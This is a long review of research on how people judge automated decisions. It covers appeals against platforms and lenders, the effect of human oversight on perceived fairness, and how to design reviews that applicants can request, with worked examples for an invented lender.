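The format could also have contributed. Respondents saw each system as a column of features. Someone who counted the good features and chose the system with more of them would value an appeal equally at every error rate, whatever her reasons for liking appeals. Wang and colleagues kept the number of features and choices within a range where earlier research had found no sign of respondents cutting corners, but a careful respondent could reasonably answer by counting features too.

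The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing didn't involve finding documents or waiting six weeks for a reply. A person may choose the system with an appeal and then decide, after a real rejection, that appealing isn't worth the effort.

The experiment still gives strong evidence against the simplest version of the instrumental account. It also shows that a firm can't assume applicants will stop wanting an appeal when its model becomes more accurate, at least for error rates between 30% and 10%. Nobody tested a system that made no errors. The experiment doesn't establish that applicants want respect, since Wang and colleagues say that standing, dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the pattern they found.

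The result from Wang and colleagues does not contradict the finding that procedure matters most after a bad outcome. They varied how often the system made mistakes, while that research varied each person's outcome, and a rejected applicant has had a bad outcome however accurate the system is.

### Appeals against social media platforms

If an appeal has value beyond correcting errors, then offering one should improve people's view of a decision. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested this in a large online experiment on content moderation, the process by which platforms remove posts and suspend accounts. They compared several appeal designs with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the algorithmic decisions and how much control people felt they had.

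Vaccaro (2020) notes in her dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, that none of the appeal designs improved these perceptions, even though users called for human review of automated decisions.

The result fits neither account well. A chance to object should have made the process seem fairer under the relational account, and should at least have made people feel more in control under the control account, but it did neither.

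According to *AppealMod* (2023), most platforms' appeal systems give users no space to explain themselves, which would be a good reason for an appeal not to help them. But when Vaccaro and colleagues let people add an explanation, users readily did so. They defended their posts, supplied context and questioned the platform's policies.

This may be compatible with the job seekers' choices because the two experiments measured different things. Wang and colleagues showed two systems side by side, which made a missing appeal hard to overlook, whereas a user whose account is suspended sees only one process. Binns and colleagues similarly found that the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. People may strongly prefer a system with an appeal when they can compare systems, but hardly notice the benefit otherwise. If so, the 15.6 points are a poor predictor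 of how reassured a rejected applicant will feel.

The users may also have wanted something that an appeal couldn't give them. Vaccaro and colleagues read what people wrote and found objections to the particular decision, but also to automation, the system's inconsistency and the purpose of moderating content. A reviewer who applies the platform's rules to one post can do little about the broader complaints.

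Even a successful appeal may not resolve such complaints. Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its automated checks suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes one of these users, Lance Brown Eyes. Facebook restored his name, but he then complained publicly about everyone else it had treated the same way. Many users had appealed individually, but Facebook changed the system only after the community went to the press.

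The same researchers then asked 33 people from groups that had had trouble with moderation (artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour) what they would want instead. In nine small workshops, the participants designed their own ways of challenging a platform. Their proposals centred on representation, better communication and more compassion. Communication and compassion are close to what people want from an authority according to the relational account. Representation goes further, because it would give these groups some say over how the platform makes decisions. But the sample was small and chosen from communities with bad experiences of moderation, and nobody measured whether a platform that adopted the proposals would reassure its users.

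*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes a more encouraging experiment by Lee and others, in which an algorithm divided things among the members of a group. Participants thought the outcome was fairer when they could correct or appeal it. But they were more like the shop manager with her sales forecast than like the social media users, because they could change the division themselves and didn't have to persuade a platform.

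### When voice looks like a sham

The title of Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios's paper suggests another explanation for their result. Someone who believes that at the end of the day Facebook does what it wants won't take an appeal form as a sign of respect. *AppealMod* reports that some users compare appealing to "speaking into a void" because they have no direct contact with a human.

In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger and three colleagues found that voice can backfire. People who'd had a say could end up less satisfied than people who'd had none, if they learned that their peers also thought the result unfair. Later researchers call this the frustration effect. Someone who has spoken can no longer suppose that the decision-maker didn't know her side of things, so she has to conclude that the decision-maker heard her and didn't care.

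In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) found a similar problem in workplaces. They studied pseudo voice, in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less, and there was more conflict in teams where employees had stopped speaking up. A survey like this can't show whether the suspicion or the conflict came first, since staff in a quarrelsome team may be quicker to suspect their manager.

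People may accept having no influence more readily than being misled about it. That could reconcile this with the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, whose students appreciated a chance to speak that couldn't affect anything. The experimenter there had already set the goal and did not pretend otherwise, whereas a manager who practises pseudo voice invites people to believe that their opinions count. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, and an experiment that varied only what people were told about their influence would be a better test.

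People can like having control that has no effect, as long as they don't find out. In her dissertation, Vaccaro found that settings for controlling a social media feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, a later paper she wrote with Hsu, Koshy and others, qualifies this finding, as its title indicates. Whether a firm may offer people a voice that has no effect is a separate, ethical question.

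A lender's refused applicants can't easily tell whether a reviewer seriously considered their appeal. Each sees one appeal and one result, and a reviewer who never read the file can send the same polite letter as one who spent an hour on it. Nine in ten refusals at the invented lender are sound, so even an excellent reviewer would uphold most of them. Applicants learn more by comparing their experiences with others', but that is also how people in Folger's experiments came to feel worse about having spoken.

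*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* draws on interviews with people who had lost their accounts on the two platforms and tried to recover them through the platforms' own appeals. Transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers. The interviewees found the appeals opaque and unjust, and the study likens the system to an algorithmic "cop, jury and judge". People who lost their accounts are more likely than most to think badly of the process, so the interviews can't establish how common this experience is. They do show that some people went through an appeal without feeling that anyone had heard them.

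## Whether the presence of a human is enough to build trust

A lender can tell applicants that its staff oversee its automated decisions without giving them any way to appeal or state their case. Knowing that a person is somewhere in the process may still comfort an applicant who is refused.

In the title of a 2021 paper on an online experiment, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo called the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" important for public trust in AI. Results from other experiments have ranged from no detectable effect to a clear change in what people do with their money. The human's role in those experiments also varied widely, from making the decision to monitoring the software.

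### How much work the human does

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied the human's role. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and described three decisions by public authorities: whether the police should search everybody in a small area for weapons, which applicants a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they would find work.

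Each participant read about all three decisions, with the same division of labour between the officials and an algorithm in each. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

| Who does the work | Average fairness rating | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|
| Officials always do their own analysis, see the algorithm's assessment and decide | 5.20 | 5.20 |
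| Officials decide without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Officials usually rely on the algorithm and only sometimes do their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and officials can't override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

An official who examined every case raised the fairness rating by 0.56 points over the algorithm alone, while one who examined only some cases raised it by 0.20. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55 points, which would make the two gains about 0.36 and 0.13 standard deviations. Both gains are statistically significant, but the second is very small and took a large sample to detect.

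Even the algorithm that nobody could override scored above the midpoint of the scale. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that all four procedures seem acceptable and that people tolerate a fair amount of delegation. Officials who mostly followed the algorithm did about as well as officials who had no algorithm.

Participants also rated how accurate they thought each procedure was, which helps to separate reassurance from expectations about errors. They expected officials who always did their own analysis alongside the algorithm to be the most accurate, and this belief accounts for much of that procedure's lead over officials working alone. It doesn't explain why they found the algorithm alone less fair than unaided officials. They thought the two were about equally accurate, and adjusting for perceived accuracy left the gap in fairness almost unchanged. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because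 people who like a procedure may call it accurate for that reason. But the result fits the previous section's finding that job seekers' desire for human involvement did not increase when the software made more mistakes.

The loan experiment by Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, is closer to the lender's notice. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer who had applied online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday. The bank rejected Kim within hours. They told some participants that the process was fully automatic and others that a bank employee oversaw the decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low.

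The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the decision and whether and how Kim could contest it. Kim could not contest it, could send objections and new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to make a new decision. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on seven items, including whether Kim had a voice and whether the process was free of bias. Four more items covered the information Kim received.

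Oversight by the bank employee had no detectable effect on how fair participants thought the procedure was (p = 0.95). The option to contest the decision had a strong effect, accounting for about 14% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. Explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation in how fairly participants thought the bank had informed Kim.

Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their data were 7.4 times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative they tested, which is conventionally considered moderate evidence. A small effect is still possible, because with 267 participants in two groups, the margin of error is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a gain of 0.13 for an official who looks at some cases,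 which would fit inside that margin, and a gain of 0.36 for an official who looks at every case, which would not. The two experiments may therefore agree more than they seem to, since a bank employee who steps in only when the model is unsure resembles the less active official.

Participants' comments suggest why oversight did so little. Many (75 of the 267) asked for more human involvement than Kim got, whether or not their version included the bank employee. Some wanted a person to deal with borderline cases, which is roughly what the employee was there to do, but others wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody, and a few insisted that a human should make every final decision. However, 39 participants credited the algorithm with removing human bias, and those who read about the employee rated the process as slightly less consistent and slightly more biased. These differences in ratings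 come from exploratory analysis and may be noise. If they are real, people see drawbacks as well as benefits in having a human in the background, and the two could roughly cancel out.

The strong effect of contestability needs qualification too. Participants in the condition without an appeal read that Kim could not contest the decision because of time constraints, and this blunt statement may have annoyed them. The effect was also by far the largest on the item about whether the decision could be corrected, which comes close to asking whether there was an appeal. Even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of Kim's voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one.

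### When a human only monitors

Gizem Yalcin and three colleagues tested the effect of a human who only monitors the process, unlike a bank employee who reviews uncertain cases. This was one of ten studies that Rotterdam School of Management (2022) summarises. Participants learned that a company had accepted or rejected their application, such as for a loan or a membership, and whether an algorithm or an employee had made the decision. They then said what they thought of the company.

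People who had been accepted thought less well of the company if an algorithm had accepted them than if an employee had. Whether an algorithm or an employee had decided made less difference to people who had been rejected. Yalcin attributes this to how people explain their successes and failures. Accepted applicants find it easier to believe that an employee saw something special in them than that an algorithm did. Rejected applicants want to protect their self-respect, and can do so by blaming either one.

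Telling accepted customers that a person monitored the algorithm did not make up for their cooler reaction, but giving the algorithm a human-like name or picture did improve it. The Rotterdam School of Management summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they are hard to compare with the other results. If a human-like name or picture can improve a company's image more than a real supervisor can, that image is a poor guide to how well anyone checks the company's decisions.

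In another of the ten studies, customers who weren't told who had made the decision assumed that a human had. Telling these customers that staff oversee the algorithm also tells them that an algorithm decides. An experiment that compares an algorithm with oversight to one without can't measure this effect, because every participant already knows about the algorithm. A lender's notice about oversight might reassure applicants who expected full automation but disappoint those who expected a loan officer. The benefit of mentioning a human therefore depends on what people believed before, though this is not a reason to keep quiet about the algorithm.

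### Why customers followed a banker's advice

The best evidence that a human's involvement can change behaviour comes from a German savings bank. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default. They then had 27 of the bank's advisers assess some of these loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating. The advisers had the final say, and about 30% of their final recommendations differed from the model's. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

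In the autumn of 2021, research assistants asked customers in two branches to consider investing in ten of the loans. Each customer had €100 to invest in each loan, and some customers, chosen by lottery, would be paid for one of their decisions. Customers decided on all ten loans, received advice on them, and decided again. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told one group that it came from an AI, another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, and a third that it came from a banker, with no mention of an AI.

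Among the 130 customers analyzed, those told that a banker had worked with the AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those told that it came from the AI alone. The advice sometimes differed between the groups, and the estimate adjusts for that. On the four loans where the banker and the AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without.

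Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice just as much as those who heard about both advisers, so it can't have been the combination that impressed them. Yang and colleagues propose that the banker works as a *peripheral cue*, a term from a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. According to the theory, people sometimes take the central route, carefully weighing the content of a message, such as its reasoning and facts. At other times they take the peripheral route and respond to something else about the message, such as how they feel about the person who delivers it. A peripheral cue is a feature that persuades without giving the listener any information about whether the message is correct.

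A banker's involvement would work through the central route if it made a customer think that a recommendation was more likely to be right. It would be a peripheral cue if it only made her feel better about acting on the recommendation. Yang and colleagues suggest this might happen because she feels that somebody shares the responsibility if the loan goes bad, trusts a person emotionally in a way she doesn't trust software, or feels some social pressure to agree.

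The theory predicts that peripheral cues will matter more when people are unsure. The banker raised advice-following by 21 points on the riskier loans and by 9 points on the safer ones, and only the increase for riskier loans was statistically significant. The difference between these increases is in the predicted direction, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that it could be due to chance.

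To test the explanation more directly, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 87 German speakers. This time everybody received identical advice and learned that it was correct about 70% of the time. The banker still had an effect, but it shrank to 7 points. Before learning who would advise them, participants had guessed how accurate each kind of adviser would be. On average, they guessed close to 70% for an AI and significantly lower for a banker. When the researchers adjusted for guesses about the AI and about a banker with an AI, the effect of the banker barely changed. Participants who had felt unsure about their own decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker than in the AI, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often.

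There is fairly good evidence that the effect did not come from a belief that the advice was better, because the researchers asked about accuracy directly and gave everyone the same figure. The evidence that emotional trust explains the effect is weaker. Participants rated their trust after making their final decisions, so those who had followed the advice may have reported more trust to match their choice. The rival explanation, that participants trusted the adviser's competence, was also poorly tested. Answers to the three questions meant to measure this trust were barely consistent with each other, and the researchers had to drop one question.

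Customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker involved than with the AI alone, because they followed the advice more often and it was right for seven of the ten loans. The banker had not improved the advice, so better quality does not explain any extra confidence she inspired. Bad advice from her would presumably have been just as persuasive, a risk Yang and colleagues warn about.

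These customers were users, like the shop manager with her sales forecast. Unlike the loan applicant, they could ignore the advice and keep their money. The experiment shows that a banker made people more willing to act on a recommendation, but not that a banker's involvement would make an applicant feel better about being refused.

### When people can choose a human decision-maker

In *Worse Than Human?*, law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch gave more than 4,000 Americans the choice to avoid an algorithm. Each respondent imagined one of four situations: a coffee shop deciding who would get a gift card, a bank deciding on a loan, a hospital selecting patients for a promising clinical trial, or a traffic court deciding whether to impose a fine.

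The slim majority for the algorithm, 52.2%, is weak evidence of what people prefer when all else is equal, because the survey also varied the price, speed and accuracy of each option. When nobody knew the error rates and the options were otherwise the same, 65% chose the human. That share was 60% when both had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones. Practical advantages easily outweighed this preference. According to Bambauer and Risch's summary for Brookings, 61% took the algorithm when it offered a lower cost or a greater benefit. When one option made many errors and the other few, 74% chose the more accurate one. The starting point, which the researchers assigned at random, also mattered: 62% of those who began with the algorithm stayed with it, while only 42% of those who began with a human switched to it.

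Bambauer and Risch report that people are more likely to prefer a human as the stakes rise. In their study, 56.4% of respondents chose the algorithm for the gift card, while 56% chose the human for the traffic fine. The loan doesn't fit this pattern very well. It surely matters more than a $10 or $20 gift card, yet 58.4% chose the algorithm, statistically the same share as for the gift card. If the four groups were about equal in size, the overall average implies that respondents split roughly evenly over the clinical trial, even though a sick person would probably care about it more than a fine of several hundred dollars.

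So something other than the stakes may explain the result for the fine. Of the four situations, only the traffic court involves accusing the respondent of wrongdoing, and people facing an accusation may want to tell their side to somebody. The survey can't confirm this, because the situations differ in many other ways. The loan experiment also gives little support to the idea that the stakes explain the result. Its participants agreed that a home loan mattered more than a holiday loan, but oversight by the bank employee made no detectable difference to the fairness of either.

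The survey also covers replacing the algorithm with a human rather than having a human supervise it. A respondent's preference for a human judge over a computer therefore doesn't show that she would find a supervised computer more acceptable.

### Which explanation fits the results

The experiments differ in several ways, any of which might explain why some found an effect of human involvement and others did not. The table leaves out the survey by Bambauer and Risch, in which a human replaces the algorithm.

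| Experiment | What the human does | Who responded | Outcome | Measure | Effect compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Examines every case and decides | Onlookers | Unknown | Fairness rating | +0.56 points out of 7 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Examines some cases and can decide | Onlookers | Unknown | Fairness rating | +0.20 points out of 7 |
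| Yang and colleagues | Has the final say on advice | Bank customers investing money | Not yet known | Following the advice | +15.5 percentage points |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Oversees low-confidence decisions | Onlookers | Rejection | Fairness rating | None detected |
| Rotterdam School of Management | Monitors the algorithm | People judging their own application | Acceptance | Opinion of the company | Did not offset the weaker reaction |

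Whether people are judging their own case or somebody else's does not explain why these results differ. Onlookers valued the official who examined every case but not the bank employee who oversaw Kim's application. Among people with something at stake themselves, customers responded to the banker, but accepted applicants did not view the company more favorably when a person monitored its algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want each procedure for a decision about themselves and for decisions about the public, and the answers didn't seem to differ. Real decision subjects could still react differently, since imagining a police search is not the same as undergoing one, but none of these results suggest that they do.

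The type of measure doesn't separate the studies that found an effect from those that didn't, either. Fairness ratings showed an effect in one experiment and none in another, although participants in both saw only one division of labour. Comparing options side by side, as the job seekers did, may well make an effect look larger. But the bank customers made no such comparison, and the banker still affected their decisions about real money.

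These measures also aren't interchangeable. A customer can follow a banker's advice without thinking the procedure any fairer, and an applicant can think a procedure fair without wanting to do business with the company again. This may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments, which will remain until somebody uses several of the measures in the same experiment.

The outcome of the decision is a more likely explanation for the different results. Yalcin's studies compared acceptance with rejection and found that who made the decision mattered less when it was a rejection. The application in Kim's study was rejected, whereas the experiments in which human involvement helped left the outcome open. This is a problem for a lender that hopes to comfort refused applicants, since they would benefit least from knowing that a human was involved.

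But the outcome can't explain everything. Having a person monitor the algorithm didn't help even when the news was good. Yalcin's explanation also depends on people protecting their self-respect, and Kim's rejection didn't threaten the people reading about it. Bad news doesn't make people indifferent to procedure in general, because explanations and the option to contest the decision still improved ratings after Kim's rejection.

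The human's role is the explanation that best fits the results. People responded to officials who examined every case and to a banker with the final say, but barely or not at all to officials who looked now and then, an employee who handled uncertain cases, or a person who monitored. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide the strongest support, because they changed only the human's workload and the fairness rating rose from 4.84 to 5.20. The official had full discretion in both versions, so formal authority was not enough to produce the larger effect. Participants seem to have cared whether the official would actually look at the case.

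At least one study did not find that human involvement helped. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research by Wang and others (not the job-seeker experiment) that found no evidence that having a human supervise each of the algorithm's decisions made the process seem fairer. People may think supervising a decision counts for less than making it, even when the supervisor sees every case. The effect may also be real but so small that some experiments will miss it.

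Participants might also have ignored the employee because of the details of Kim's case. The employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence was low, and participants did not learn whether it had been low for Kim. They could reasonably have assumed that nobody at the bank had seen the application. Similarly, a refused applicant who reads that staff oversee her lender's automated decisions does not know whether anyone has looked at her file, even if the notice is true.

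## How to design a review that people can ask for

An applicant who asks for a review and gets one at least knows that somebody has looked at her file. The lender could instead have the same staff check applications before it sends out decisions. This choice affects the cost of review more than any other part of the design, and applicants don't seem to prefer the cheaper option.

### Before the decision or on appeal

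Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue that software should make every initial decision and human experts should review only the few that people contest. They draw on the court system, where appeal judges hear only some of the cases that lower courts have decided. They think experts are most useful at the appeal stage because they can reason about moral or legal questions and consider facts about a case that are hard to put into numbers.

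Their examples are mainly medical, such as the allocation of donated organs, and the comparison with courts fits loans less well. Someone who loses at trial has already had a hearing, and may have a lawyer who can tell her whether to appeal. A refused loan applicant gets her first hearing only when she appeals.

Review on request saves labour, though. Suppose the invented lender's staff need 5 minutes to check an application and 30 minutes to review an appeal with new documents. If one in ten of the 2,000 wrongly refused applicants appeals, and one in fifty of the 18,000 rightly refused applicants does, the lender receives 200 + 360 = 560 appeals a year.

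| Arrangement | Cases | Minutes per case | Staff hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every application before the decision | 100,000 | 5 | 8,333 |
| Check every refusal before it goes out | 20,000 | 5 | 1,667 |
| Review appeals from the few who ask | 560 | 30 | 280 |
| Review appeals if every refused applicant asked | 20,000 | 30 | 10,000 |

Reviewing 560 appeals takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to check every application. But the saving depends on most refused applicants not appealing. If all 20,000 appealed, the lender would spend more time on appeals than checking every application would have taken. A lender that relies on appeals therefore saves money when its appeal form is hard to find, even if nobody hid it on purpose.

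Appeals are also cheap because they correct so little. The reviewers see 200 of the wrong refusals and, if they reverse half of those as before, put 100 right, at 2.8 hours each. Suppose a five-minute check of every refusal caught only a quarter of the wrong ones, because the checker has no new documents to go on. The check would still correct 500, at 3.3 hours each. On these figures a correction costs nearly the same either way, and the appeal-only system is cheaper mainly because it makes fewer corrections. (All of this assumes that staff never spoil a sound decision, which is optimistic, since Sele and Chugunova found that adding a human made decisions less accurate.)

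Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) presented two experiments on which arrangement applicants prefer, in a conference poster on what they call the ex-post appeal process. Three of these researchers also worked on the appeal-only proposal. In the first experiment, 295 people on Prolific imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between human oversight before they received the decision and human oversight on appeal. An algorithm made the initial decision for some of them, and a person made it for others. People preferred the earlier oversight, which Xia and colleagues attributed to aversion to algorithms.

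Somebody with nothing against algorithms might choose the same way. A check before the decision requires no effort from the applicant and may spare her a refusal. One easily overlooked drawback is that a member of staff who checks every application can also turn an approval into a refusal. An appeal system doesn't carry this risk, because only people who were refused a loan would appeal.

The second experiment, with 974 people, tested whether their preference would change if they were told that a human revision could go in their favour but also against them, especially if the initial decision was already favourable. Some participants were told this, and everyone then rated their preference from 1 (absolutely prefer oversight before the decision) to 7 (absolutely prefer oversight on appeal).

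Xia and colleagues report that the explanation shifted people's preferences towards appeals. Its effect depended on whether an algorithm or a person had made the initial decision, and this interaction accounted for 2% of the variation in the answers. If the four groups were about equal in size, the explanation's effect differed by roughly half a standard deviation between people who faced an algorithm and people who faced a human, which is a moderate difference. The interaction doesn't show which arrangement most people ended up preferring, because a group's preferences can shift a long way towards appeals and the group can still, on average, want the check beforehand.

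Xia and colleagues describe the explanation as a nudge that triggers analytical thinking. The explanation looks more like a relevant fact that people hadn't considered. It left out other relevant facts, including that an appeal-only system leaves mistakes in place for everyone who doesn't appeal. A sentence about that might have changed people's minds back. The drawback also disappears if the bank checks only its refusals.

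Evidence that human judgement is less reliable than statistical prediction also weakens the case for appeals. Xia and colleagues cite this evidence, from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work, as one reason against review before the decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* uses the same work to argue against a right to a human appeal, on the grounds that adding human review tends to produce more mistakes. If Meehl's finding counts against human review before a decision, it should also count to some extent against review afterwards. The best reply is that an appeal brings in new evidence. An applicant can send proof that the missed payment belongs to a stranger, whereas someone who checks her file beforehand usually sees only what the model saw.

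### Who reviews and what they can change

A lender that offers appeals has to decide who will hear them. The 2022 experiment by Lyons and others suggests that rejected borrowers care less about this than about the type of review and how long it takes. But people's beliefs about the decision-maker do seem to affect whether they think a process is fair.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues studied those beliefs using a model of trustworthiness from organisational psychology. The model divides trustworthiness into ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (goodwill towards the person concerned) and integrity (adherence to principles that person finds acceptable).

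The researchers recruited 223 people online and described a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI evaluated a property that someone had reported, and the city sent the owner a warning based on that evaluation. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's output and decided whether to send the warning. Participants rated the decision-maker on all three qualities and then the fairness of the process, on scales from −3 to 3.

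Having a civil servant decide made a large difference to perceived ability, accounting for 32% of the variation in ratings. It accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived benevolence, although participants didn't find the decision kind either with a civil servant (average rating −0.49) or without one (−1.68). Perceived integrity was also higher with the civil servant, but that result came from an unplanned analysis.

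Perceived fairness rose by 0.42 points for each extra point of perceived ability and by 0.63 for each extra point of perceived integrity. Perceived benevolence made no significant difference after controlling for the other two. A further analysis suggested that the civil servant improved perceived fairness by making the decision-maker seem to have more ability and integrity.

These effects are much clearer than any effect of the bank employee in the experiment about Kim's loan, perhaps because the civil servant decided every case the AI passed on.

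The result is less certain to carry over to appeals. The civil servant acted before the owner heard anything, whereas a reviewer on appeal has to correct a colleague's or a machine's mistake, and people may doubt that she wants to. Participants also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so a general liking for the process could have produced the same correlations. Still, if the result applies, a lender would do better to tell applicants what the reviewer knows and what rules she follows than to show them a photograph of a smiling loan officer.

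Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands and Spain. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports what these people would want if a city wrongly accused them. They generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought an AI reviewer could not change the result, while a person could answer unusual questions and deal with grey areas. Many also wanted the reviewer to be an expert in AI, but few loan officers have that expertise.

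The interviewees hoped for somebody who would listen and try to find a solution, and one dreaded getting a "nameless bureaucrat". A few described contesting a decision as a fight in which the reviewer has more power and more information. Many wanted an independent third party, such as a watchdog, to ask questions on their behalf. One said this person should know as much as the city but have had no part in building the system.

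Treating such wishes as a specification would be a mistake. Of the 21 interviewees, 20 judged a decision-maker's integrity by how the software reached its result, and they wanted the software to cite a rule they had broken rather than a probability. But when Yurrita and colleagues varied how the software reached its result among the 223 participants in the experiment, they found no significant difference in perceived integrity. Interviewees also made many requests for empathy, but perceived benevolence did not predict fairness in the experiment. Perhaps people want kindness for its own sake and don't regard it as part of fairness.

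Any reviewer needs the power to decide afresh, as in a merits review, but onlookers may not notice whether she has it. In the experiment about Kim, people gave similar ratings for how much say Kim had whether objections went back to the same system or a different person was asked for a new decision. A lender could therefore offer the weaker appeal, to the same system, and look almost as generous.

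The reviewer may also need the power to affect later decisions. One interviewee suggested that a reviewer who finds a mistake should stop the system from flagging the same person again. Otherwise the refused applicant might win her appeal in March and have to prove the same thing in September, when she applies for a credit card.

### Talking, waiting and paying

The interviewees wanted to talk to the officials involved even before they contested anything, so that they could ask what a technical term meant or what the city thought they had done. Their preferred channel varied with the complexity of the decision, the stakes, their past experiences and the language they would have to use. A lender that offers only a telephone line will suit some applicants and put off others.

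Conversation also favours people who are good at it. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how people in two places challenge official decisions made without algorithms, in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*. Around Boston, they interviewed applicants for public housing and rental vouchers. Near Chennai in southern India, they interviewed members of the Irula, a tribal community with a long history of landlessness, who were applying for the free land deeds they need to build a house. In both places, they also interviewed officials and the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who help applicants.

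Many of the Irula women were reluctant to meet officials alone. A few said that, unlike educated people, "we can't speak well or courageously." The officials came from dominant castes and could choose whom to listen to. People like a human reviewer partly because they expect they can influence one, but those who most need a review may have the least influence. A lender can reduce the problem by accepting written appeals and by letting a friend or adviser speak for the applicant. The charity's coordinators near Chennai did something similar when they went to meetings with the villagers.

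The reviewer should reply quickly, but the applicant should have enough time to request the review. If she has to sign with the more expensive lender before the reviewer replies, she loses most of the £1,000 that a reversal would have saved her. But she also needs time to decide whether to appeal and to collect her evidence. Boston-area applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority. That limit helps the authority close cases and avoid leaving homes empty, but an applicant who doesn't know to watch for the letter can easily miss the deadline. A lender has less reason to set a short deadline because it has no homes to fill.

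In theory, a fee would discourage weak appeals but not strong ones. Asking for a review was worth £30 to the applicant who put her chance of reversal at 5%, so a £30 fee would leave her with nothing to gain. The applicant who was 80% sure that the refusal was wrong would still come out £350 ahead. But this works only if people can judge their own cases, and someone who has just been refused a loan may not have £30 to spare. Refunding the fee to successful applicants would be fairer, but it wouldn't help anyone who can't pay upfront.

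An appeal can cost people money even when there is no fee. Karusala and colleagues found that Irula families lost income when they took time off work to travel to government offices, and also paid for transport and photocopies. The people who rent out their homes thought it unfair to have to spend time correcting an AI's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation if they turned out to be innocent. Compensation would reverse the usual incentive, because the lender would have to pay whenever an applicant proved that a refusal was wrong.

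### Where people drop out

People give up at several points between an unfavourable decision and a remedy. Suppose wrongly refused applicants face five obstacles, and 37% of those who reach each one go no further. About one in ten will get past all five, which gives the 200 justified appeals in the example. If the lender removed one obstacle, the number would rise to about 315, still less than a sixth of the 2,000 wrong refusals. The percentages are invented, but they show why a clearer letter on its own may achieve less than its designers hope.

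People may assume that a human made the decision, as customers did in one of the Rotterdam studies. For their interviews, Yurrita and colleagues wrote a warning letter based on Amsterdam's procedures. It opens with the accusation and a possible penalty of up to €21,750, then gives the owner six weeks to object by telephone. It mentions the use of AI last, under "Additional information". The owner has to enter a case number on a website to find out how AI affected the case.

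The wording of such a letter also matters. In it, the city invites an owner who disagrees to "provide an explanation for this violation", which assumes there was a violation. An innocent owner might reasonably conclude that the city will listen to excuses but not to a denial.

Next, people need to know what they are supposed to answer. All 21 interviewees first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers gave them a list of the factors behind an imaginary score, such as the street code (+3.87), whether the person who reported them was anonymous (+2.5) and the floor area (+0.63). One interviewee asked for the concrete reason instead, saying, "Don't give me these numbers." The list may accurately explain the score, but an owner can't learn from it which rule she is suspected of breaking or what would prove that she hasn't.

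More technical detail helped only some interviewees. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they couldn't see what they would do with the information. Those who had worked on AI fairness wanted to question the choice of data and how the city had developed the model. One interviewee sensibly suggested putting a simple diagram of his own case at the front and the details at the end for anyone who wants them.

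Even with a good explanation, people need someone to help them act on it. Karusala and colleagues describe a woman whom the housing authority near Boston had denied priority status. Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through a successful appeal, but she still didn't know the reason when the researchers asked. Other applicants had no such help. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the study, notes that many people in the United States did not know whom to call, while in the Indian villages charity workers went door to door. It suggests asking applicants whether they would like an introduction to someone who can help, rather than only printing contact details.

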